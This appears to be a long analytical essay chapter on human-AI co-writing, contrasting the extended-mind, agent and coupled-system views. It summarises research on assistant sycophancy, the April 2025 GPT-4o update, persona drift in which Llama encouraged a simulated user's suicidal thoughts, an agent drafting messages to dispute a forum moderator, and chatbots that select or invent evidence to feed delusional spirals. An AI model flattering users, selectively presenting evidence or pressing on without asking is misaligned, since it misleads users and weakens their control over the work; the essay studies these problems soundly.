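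Clark and Chalmers didn't want every book in a library to count as part of its readers' minds, so in "The Extended Mind" they picked out four features of Otto's relation to his notebook. A user's relation to a post-trained assistant has some of these features.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The analyst's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | He carries it everywhere | She uses it every working day, though its maker can change it halfway through the report |
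| He can get at the information without difficulty | He turns to the page | A reply takes seconds, but the same question may bring a different answer tomorrow |
| He accepts what he finds automatically | He trusts it as Inga trusts her memory | This holds only if she stops checking |
| He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there for that reason | He wrote it down himself | This holds for notes she saved, and fails for a paragraph the AI has just written |

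Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that belief requires the last of these. Without it, whether the assistant counts as part of the analyst's mind depends mostly on whether she accepts its output automatically. As long as she checks what the AI writes, it looks more like a source she consults. Once she accepts its output as Otto accepts his notebook, it counts as part of her mind, but she also has what an engineer would call automation bias. Otto's trust is reasonable because he wrote the entries, but the analyst has no such reason to trust a growth rate that the AI has just produced.

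The four features apply to beliefs, but the broader proposal also covers activities. Working out a chapter's structure in a long exchange could be part of the analyst's thinking even if nothing the AI writes counts as one of her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that one person's beliefs might serve as the notebook does for another, for example in an unusually interdependent couple. Since a spouse has preferences, an assistant with dispositions of its own could also be part of someone's extended mind. The thesis therefore doesn't require that the human alone directs the thinking. It can't support that claim either, because part of a person's mind can be outside their control, as with habits of thought they never chose and would get rid of if they could.

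In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems from whatever was available, and that working with AI continues the habit. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more novel moves after programs had surpassed them, and didn't merely copy the programs' moves. He also wants people to get better at judging when to trust which resource, and this is hard to reconcile with automatic trust. The Go result is encouraging, but a Go player learns within hours whether an original move lost the game, while the analyst's client may not find out for two years whether dividing the market by building age was a good idea.

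### Doubts among the authors and their readers

Kees and janus acknowledged that their plan might not work, since much of the evidence was anecdotal. According to the appendix, GPT-3 "has not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research and was valuable mainly for what janus learned from it about such models. In an earlier comment, janus had called GPT-3 transformative and told a critic that anyone who had found janus's work helpful was indebted to GPT-3 as well. These statements can both be true if the help was mostly indirect. But they come from one enthusiast, and nobody compared janus's work with what it would have been without the model.

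The plan might also lead to the agents it was meant to avoid. The essay compares this to designing a missile. Engineers can improve its shape and the way they aim it, but they can't predict the wind, so at some point the easiest way to make it more accurate is to install a computer that corrects its course. That makes the missile more useful and a little more like an agent. Something similar could happen with Loom. A record of the analyst's choices would be good data for training a program to make them for her, which would save her hours but mean that she no longer guided the model herself.

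The authors worried most that people building more powerful AI could use the same methods as people trying to make it safe. They considered avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, but expected that the more effective these barriers were, the less the methods would speed up anyone's research. This danger has little bearing on ordinary work such as a market report.

Readers questioned the claim that the human is "the only one steering". David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Nicholas Kees Dupuis agreed that this was important, and replied that the whole point was to find out how to build systems in which the human stays fully in control. The reply is a fair defence of a research proposal,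 but it turns the claim from a description into an aim. The essay had already acknowledged a significant risk of building systems in which the human isn't the source of agency, because few people have made their intuitions about agency precise.

A rough test is still possible. Several analysts could write the same report in Loom using one base model, then write a comparable report using another. If their conclusions varied with the analyst but hardly with the model, that would be good evidence that the humans were steering. If the conclusions changed whenever the model did, the model would be doing much of the steering. *Cyborgism* reports no such experiment.

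Another commenter, who admired the essay, wrote that the human does steer in an important sense, but that the claim is false without conditions, because steering also happens within the model's part of the path. The essay's answer is that a model without preferences never tries to take the text anywhere. But a model can steer the text without trying to. If a base model learned from a great many optimistic trade articles, most of its continuations of a text on heat pumps may be optimistic, and the analyst will have to work against them at every branch. If the model has no preferences, nothing in it would work to undo her choices, but the options it gives her still might not be neutral.

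Later experience supports the commenter. When janus tried the GPT-4 base model, it was clearly more intelligent than its predecessor and harder to redirect. Once the model had inferred something from the text, selecting continuations or adding contrary evidence often failed to change its direction, and janus sometimes could not reach certain outcomes. Gwern attributed this to training on more and better text, which leads a model to make stronger predictions and draw more from every detail of a prompt, including hints the writer never intended. These are one user's impressions, but they count against the essay's central claim, and janus co-wrote the essay. They also suggest that a base model could become harder to steer as it improves, even without post-training.

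A commenter called Flipnash warned that after long sessions, the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text can disappear, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. The user can then be hurt by anything a generated character says, and such characters may say anything. Flipnash also warned about lost sleep and the models' tendency to continue a negative train of thought. In reply, janus, who had experienced the same merging and had designed interfaces to bring it about, said that seeing many continuations side by side gave some protection because it shows how arbitrary each one is. Some continuations still affected janus, who recommended the practice only to psychologically healthy and resilient people.

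In response to the suggestion that prolonged exposure might have severe effects, janus said, half in jest, "I was already like this before." The exchange shows that two people had experienced the immersion, but it can't show how common harm is. An ordinary chat window also lacks the protection janus described, since the analyst sees one reply at a time, in the voice of one steady character.

### What is left of the argument for assistants and agents

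Most people who use AI use post-trained assistants, which increasingly work as agents. By the reasoning of *Cyborgism*, these assistants bring in the second set of preferences that the method was supposed to keep out. The essay describes ChatGPT as playing a limited character with a clear bias towards answering in the same sort of way. So someone who talks to an assistant all day and takes comfort from the idea of an extended mind is relying on an argument that excludes her case. Some developers still publish base models, and the original argument stands for those, though the doubts about neutral options still apply.

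Parts of the method carry over. The analyst can ask an assistant for eight outlines instead of one. In many chat products she can also edit an early message to start a new branch without the 12% in it. That may work better than arguing with an AI that has three weeks of consistent drafts in its context. But all eight outlines come from the same model, so if it tends to please her, that tendency will shape all of them.

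An agent leaves a writer fewer choices than Loom does. Suppose she writes a forty-page report in Loom and picks one of eight continuations for each of 120 paragraphs. Her choices carry up to 360 bits. If an agent writes the whole report and she only accepts or rejects it, her decision carries at most one bit. Her instructions beforehand and her comments afterwards can add much more, so how much she directs the agent depends on how often she stops it and how much she writes to it. One reader of the essay expected agents to outcompete steered models anyway, because the human slows the work down.

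A commenter called trevor, in a discussion with janus about GPT-4, was more concerned about who runs the model. Trevor thought independent systems on servers run by people one knows were mostly safe, but that a large company might reward its model for keeping subscribers engaged, and the model could learn to exploit whatever they revealed about their thinking. Trevor presented this as a risk, without observations to support it. It is still a concrete example of the objection about a second set of preferences, since those preferences could come from a business plan.

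Proponents have continued to develop the idea, mostly in essays and experimental tools. The AI Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence includes *The Compleat Cybornaut* and *Philosophical Cyborg*, both from 2023. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page lists *Pantheon Interface*, which Kees and Sofia Vanhanen published in July 2024. In Pantheon, a person writes down a train of thought while AI characters comment on it, so the person keeps the main thread and can ignore the comments.

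On LessWrong, janus also reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a post-trained model from Anthropic, had submitted a comment to the forum while operating a computer as an agent. A moderator at first rejected the comment because it wasn't clearly the work of a human, and the model drafted private messages to dispute the decision. According to janus, readers could reconstruct much of the session from the revision history of the model's files, which included a script and its own experiments.

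## The view that the AI is an agent with dispositions of its own

A model that drafts private messages to dispute a moderator's decision is hard to describe as an extension of anybody's mind. On the agent view, an assistant brings stable tendencies of its own to the work, and these affect the result whether or not the user wants them to or the company that made the assistant intended them. The analyst's assistant might defend the 12% growth rate because she seems attached to it, state it more firmly than the data allow, and finish the chapter as requested when it should have stopped to ask where the figure came from.

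### How a model acquires dispositions

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns from examples of good replies. The model learns the manner of these replies as well as their content. If many of them open by praising the question, and few tell the user that the question rests on a mistake, the model will tend to do the same.

In the next step, the model's own replies earn scores from people or from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two replies they would prefer. Training favours the replies that score well. A common assumption is that if replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

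P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user and half object, and that people prefer the agreeing reply 55 times in 100. The difference in reward is then only 0.2. With β at 0.1, however, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model.

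Other habits could arise in the same way. A rater who can't check a growth rate may still reward a reply for sounding sure of it. A grader that checks whether the model completed the task may give no credit for a good question. Developers also want models that finish tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents it as an advance that GPT-5.5 "asks for less guidance" than earlier models and keeps going until the work is done. This helps the analyst when she needs a table by noon, but in week one it may mean the model doesn't ask the question that would have exposed the 12% as a guess.

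Researchers have most often blamed sycophancy on the raters, but two papers from 2026 weaken that explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to examine three collections of human choices between replies. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply in about 59% of pairs in two collections and 52% in the third. Often the agreement was appropriate, because the user's claim was true. When users made mistaken moral claims, the results depended on who was judging. Agreeable replies had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values across five countries.

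Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measured social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. The base models scored between 41% and 53%, and supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to between 74% and 84%. Preference training, which came next, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so commercial models may have developed differently. Still, a developer who wants a less sycophantic model should probably look at the example replies used in fine-tuning as well as the raters.

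The same paper also gives reason to doubt that a base model will leave all the steering to the human. In a test where a user stated an opinion and asked which of two positions the model supported, the base models took the user's side about 72% of the time. They may only have been continuing the text in the spirit it began, as a simulator should, but the analyst would still get agreement.

Developers increasingly let a model do the scoring, which can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on each of twenty such values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when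 the grader favoured the value, and in 36.9% when the grader favoured its opposite. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and kept growing. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase sycophancy. When they chose twenty values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others made it less so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. It completed the release on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

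OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

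The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a sycophantic model earns approval. If OpenAI had asked the analyst whether she was satisfied with the assistant's support for her 12%, she would probably have said yes.

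On the tool view, this was a product defect followed by a quick recall, and that description fits. The agent view also explains why flattering writers, encouraging angry people and endorsing rash decisions all became more common after a single change to the rewards. Although these are different acts on different subjects, one would expect them to increase together if training had altered a general tendency. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a user in the middle of a long project could have had a noticeably different partner on Saturday without knowing why.

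### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models do better, at least by their makers' measurements. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't.

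Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations in which people push back. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects as well. However, Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its own products, and it acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The relationship results also may not apply to work on a market report, though the analyst pushed back too when she questioned the 12%.

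Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared fourteen models from several companies, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Given only the message, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The rate rose for every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

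Length alone did not make the models more agreeable. Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points when the message followed a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding, but rose by between 1.7 and 2.55 points when it followed a long conversation that revealed a person's character and circumstances. Six weeks of sales tables may therefore do little harm, but remarks about how much the analyst needs this client might do more. The models also gave in to users who seemed closed to disagreement 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. All the users were synthetic, so the study measures how sensitive models are to such cues, not how often the problem occurs in practice.

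Percentages from different tests of sycophancy are hard to compare. One of the finished models that Yang and colleagues tested scored 42.6% on SycEval, a widely used test, and 91.7% on a test of agreement with opinions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the tester rephrases the user's assertion as a question. It also warns that most tests rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception.

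### Whether the assistant stays in character

A disposition is only useful for prediction if it lasts, and a sustained partnership gives it many chances to change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such changes inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, and for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis. The consultant and reviewer roles lie towards the assistant's end, and the ghost and hermit roles towards the other.

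They then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing help, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. The analyst usually asks for edits, technical answers and bounded tasks, and requests like these kept the models in character. A model might drift if she confided that she was afraid of losing her job. It might also drift if she asked for a chapter in the voice of a bitter heating installer, since requests for a particular authorial voice caused drift too.

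Drift matters because models that had moved away from the assistant's end gave harmful answers more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its earlier position, so going back to ordinary work would probably move it back toward the assistant's end. Fifteen turns is much shorter than six weeks, however, and nobody knows whether larger commercial models drift in the same way.

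An assistant can also be sycophantic while staying in character. The axis measures how closely a model resembles its usual assistant character, which may itself include a habit of agreeing. For work like the market report, that character is probably a bigger problem than any departure from it.

### Whose aims the dispositions serve

The maker of the analyst's assistant, not the analyst, chose the examples and rewards that produced these tendencies. The largest makers publish documents about the behaviour they want, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both distinguish the company, the *operator* (a business that builds a product on the model) and the user. In the Model Spec, the company's rules override an operator's instructions, which override a user's. Anthropic's constitution gives the three parties trust in roughly the same order, though less strictly, and it forbids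 operators to turn the model against its users' basic interests. If the analyst uses an assistant that a market-data firm has built into its software, the firm could instruct it to suggest the firm's own figures first, and she might never see that instruction.

Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. In its work on relationship advice, the model wrote two replies to each invented situation, and a separate copy of the model graded how well each reply followed the constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly and avoid encouraging excessive use. But such documents describe what a company hopes for, and training may produce something else. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, yet OpenAI released the sycophantic April 2025 update.

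Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy keeps people engaged, while users bear most of the risk. This commercial motive supports trevor's worry that a company might reward its model for keeping subscribers. The GPT-4o update doesn't show such a plan, however. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, got a model that was too sycophantic, and withdrew it within days, so a disposition can arise by accident and serve nobody's aims, including the maker's.

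### Why a small lean matters

Errors in different decisions can cancel out, but only if they go in opposite directions. Suppose the analyst and her assistant make 100 decisions about the report, and the error in each moves the final forecast up or down by 1 unit at random. If the errors are independent, their total is typically about √100, or 10 units. If the assistant instead nudges every decision upward by 0.3 units, the total is 100 × 0.3, or 30 units, even though each nudge is less than a third the size of a random error. The total grows in proportion to the number of decisions when there is a constant lean, but only with the square root of that number when the errors are random.

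| Decisions | Typical total of random errors of size 1 | Total of a constant lean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 44 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 |

When both are present, the lean is also hard to detect early because random error hides it. The lean takes about 11 decisions to equal the typical random error and about 44 to reach twice that size, which is roughly when a statistician would begin to take it seriously. The analyst could examine any ten of the assistant's suggestions, find each one reasonable, and miss the lean.

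The illustration assumes that the decisions add up and that nobody corrects the forecast. In a real report, many decisions have nothing to do with the forecast, and a sceptical client may cut the total in half. But one upward nudge can also lead to another, as when the chapter on factory capacity relied on an inflated chapter on demand. The lean also does not cancel out across people, since thousands of analysts may be using the same model.

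### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A model's bias might also affect what its user believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on a version of GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favour social media in one group and oppose it in another. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

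The researchers had trouble keeping the assistant opinionated. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model began to follow the participant, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. Without it, the model would have reinforced whatever the participant already thought. An assistant can therefore mislead the analyst by agreeing with her firm views, or by supplying an opinion when she has none.

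A newer study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, tested the effect on people's beliefs more carefully. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured testing. Those who received the suggestions ended up more favourable to testing than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the AI's arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

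The second experiment used GPT-4 and 1,097 people, whose opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Unlike those who wrote alone, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved away from their earlier positions. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most participants rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

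These experiments are strong evidence of what a biased assistant can do. They can't show how biased ordinary assistants are, because the researchers built in a strong bias. The researchers also used models that companies have since replaced, and measured opinions only in the short term. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the cause of the change in opinions is still unknown. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily.

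*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible account of how the suggestions shape what people write. Its researchers interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the direction it gave them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. The analyst was in the same position when she accepted the division by building age. She altered it freely but never found out how she would have divided the market herself.

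An assistant can also be biased without anyone instructing it to be. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays about whether money buys happiness. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. The study was small, and the result concerns the essays, not the writers' beliefs. But with a similar bias toward taking no side, a report on heat pumps might not give the client the recommendation they paid for.

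### What a teammate has to do

If an assistant behaves like an agent, the analyst can fairly judge it by the standards of a team. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues set out what machines would need to work with people as teammates. Each member must be able to predict what the others will do and redirect them as the work develops. The members must also establish *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they rely on one another to share, and keep it up to date. In *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), Christoffersen and Woods had likewise called for automation whose users can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and can redirect it fluently.

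Current assistants do worst on predictability. GPT-4o's character changed over a weekend. A colleague's rarely does, and people would probably ask about it if it did. An assistant's answers can also change with a profile that its software inserts, so the analyst and a coworker may get different advice on the same figures without knowing why.

The analyst and the assistant also lack common ground, though less obviously. The assistant has the text of the conversation, or notes from it, and can refer to a detail from week one that the analyst has forgotten. But it doesn't know about her phone call with the client unless she mentions it, and she may not know which old notes it has today. Klein and colleagues observed that partners in joint work usually rely on subtle signals to show they are still taking part. An assistant that has lost track of the report's purpose may give no sign of it and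 write its next paragraph as fluently as the last.

The analyst can redirect the assistant by typing a sentence, which seems like a strength, although an agent that exceeds its instructions would be an exception. In conversation, an assistant can also be too easy to redirect. Anthropic's figures show sycophancy in twice as many conversations when users push back, whereas a good teammate would yield to a better argument but not to mere insistence. Some models also make the opposite mistake and defend wrong answers.

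### Whether "disposition" is only a figure of speech

A language model can be described as having dispositions, such as a tendency to agree with people, even if a sceptic objects that it only has probabilities for the next token. Chemists call sugar soluble without supposing that it wants to dissolve. They mean that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and an experiment could prove them wrong. An experiment could also refute the claim that a model is sycophantic. All fourteen models could have ignored the user's profile, but none of them did.

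There is also evidence from inside the models. Lu and colleagues intervened directly on the activations h of two models, using the Assistant Axis v and a minimum value τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant's end. The formula changes the activations only if this value falls below τ, adding just enough to bring it back to τ. On prompts that use role-play to get a model to do harm, the intervention reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without making the models noticeably worse at mathematics or general knowledge. Yang and colleagues similarly found a direction in each of their three models that they could use to make it more or less sycophantic. Because engineers can adjust these dispositions, they are more than a figure of speech.

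A more serious doubt is whether the assistant's character is stable enough for it to have dispositions at all. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that post-training never defined the assistant coherently, so the assistant is a fictional character with few fixed traits, and the model fills in the rest from its training data. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its usual character. The assistant can still have dispositions, because a disposition can depend on conditions. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and an assistant's dispositions likewise hold under some conditions, which seem to include editing chapters and checking sums. "Sycophancy" may also turn out to be several dispositions, which would explain why the same model can score so differently on two tests.

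Calling a model an agent is a stronger claim than saying it has dispositions. Kees and janus reserved the word "agent" for something whose preferences steer a line of thought towards a particular outcome. A habit of agreeing or a programmed opinion favours the same kind of step at many points, but neither requires the model to aim at an outcome. None of these experiments shows a model planning forty pages so that a client will end up entering a market. The lean calculation doesn't depend on such planning, because a small push at each step would move the report towards that conclusion even if nothing in the model represented it as a goal.

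## The view that human and AI form one system with errors of its own

The assistant's small push at every step depends partly on what the analyst writes, and what she writes depends on the assistant's earlier replies, so the push is not just a property of the assistant. On the system view, the pair can reach beliefs or aims that neither would have reached alone, because each partner's output becomes the other's input.

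The client, for example, asked whether to enter the neighbouring country. In week two the analyst asks the AI which region would suit a first launch, in case the answer is yes. The AI drafts a launch plan, she asks about staffing for it, and by week five the report explains how to enter the market. Nobody decided to drop the original question, but each thing she asked followed from what the AI had just written.

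The view also has an optimistic version. Lin (2025), in *Cognitio Emergens*, describes scientific partnerships in which the boundary between researcher and AI dissolves and the two produce insights that neither could have produced alone. Lin also warns of "epistemic alienation", in which researchers lose interpretive control over claims they formally endorse. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that constraining the AI alone can't make it safe, and that designers should work on the coupled human-AI system. Both papers are conceptual and report no measurements. But a pair that can produce insights of its own can presumably produce errors the same way, and simple arithmetic shows how.

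### Five agreements and one test

Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that owners of older houses will buy most of the heat pumps. She mentions this to the AI, which agrees. She assumes that the AI would agree twice as often if the idea were true as if it were false, so she counts the agreement as 2-to-1 evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, then gives

new odds = old odds × P(AI agrees | true) / P(AI agrees | false)

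Suppose a user is 60% confident that an idea is right, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. The idea comes up five times, the AI agrees each time, and she doubles her odds after each agreement. Her odds rise to 1.5 × 2⁵, or 48 to 1, which is 98%. But the AI would have agreed whether or not the idea was right, so the correct likelihood ratio was 1 and she should still be at 60%.

Then she gets installers' sales records, which provide evidence of 20 to 1 against her idea and don't depend on what she or the AI thinks. If she had ignored the agreements, her odds would fall to 1.5 / 20 and her confidence to 7%. Instead, her odds fall to 48 / 20, which leaves her 71% confident, up from 60% at the start, even though the records are strong evidence against her idea.

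| Agreements she counts | Confidence before the test | Confidence after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7% |
| 1 | 75% | 13% |
| 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

One such test cancels a little over four agreements. An agreement takes seconds to get, while the sales records may take weeks.

The AI can make the analyst overconfident without flattering her. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who states a hypothesis and receives examples of what the world would look like if it were right. The user mistakes these for a fair sample of the world but otherwise reasons perfectly. They prove that such examples bring users, on average, no closer to the truth, although each user grows more confident. Of a hundred analysts who start 60% sure of an idea, about sixty would end up convinced of it and forty convinced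 of its rival, whichever is true. An assistant could cause this just by following instructions, if the analyst asked for examples of towns where older houses lead demand.

### How sycophancy can mislead an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model to explain reports of chatbot users who became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given her assumptions. She wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. It is, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

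1. She states an opinion, which she picks at random in line with her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever report, true or invented, most supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
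4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as though the bot were always impartial.

The bot has no access to the truth and no strategy for convincing her of anything. Each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward or away from the falsehood, so she becomes 99% sure of it once the reports for it outnumber those against it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

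With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare. They became more common as π rose, and were already significantly more common at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users spiralled, because the bot's replies no longer depended on the truth and a user's early opinions decided which way she went.

The model's numbers show how a false belief can sustain itself. Once the user is nearly sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so in almost every round. All the sycophantic replies then support her, as do 40% of the impartial ones. The share of replies on the side of the falsehood is

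π + 0.4 × (1 − π)

which exceeds one half when π is above 1/6. Beyond that point, the longer she talks, the more support she tends to get. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invented evidence at random, without regard to her opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every rate, since its errors were as likely to contradict her as to support her.

They then tested two remedies. One restricted the bot to true statements, so it could flatter the user only by choosing which piece of evidence to mention. The other made the user aware that the bot might be sycophantic. She began by treating every value of π as equally likely, and estimated it from the bot's replies while also learning about the vaccine.

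| | Bot may invent evidence | Bot may state only truths |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes the bot is impartial | Spirals rise to 50% of conversations | Fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.1 |
| User knows the bot may be sycophantic | Far fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.1 to 0.5 | Fewer spirals than for a trusting user, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 |

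A truthful bot can still mislead a user because true evidence can support a false claim. When the user states the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the bot's two pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. With ten pieces to choose from, the chance would be over 99%. An assistant writing about heat pumps has thousands of true facts available, so selection alone may mislead users more than the model predicts.

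Awareness works best against heavy flattery, which is easier to detect, and the spirals became less common once π reached 0.6. The truthful sycophant misled the aware user more often than the lying one did, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs some qualification. The trusting user reasons ideally, but from a false assumption about the bot. By probability theory, someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. This limit applies to the aware user on average, across the values of π she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that her remaining risk is therefore small, but add that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

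It is also hard to say where real assistants fall on the scale. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for π, from tests of earlier models. But those tests measured how often models gave sycophantic answers to set questions, not how likely a model is to pick the most flattering evidence in a long conversation.

### A delusion for two

In psychiatry, *folie à deux* is a delusion shared by two closely associated people. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a person and a chatbot can produce something similar. People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to the conversation. A worried user gets a sympathetic reply that sounds like an outside opinion, then writes a more worried message, which helps shape the next reply. If the user also sees less of other people,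 there may be nobody left to disagree with them.

To test the mechanism, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with varying degrees of paranoia whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six characters, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

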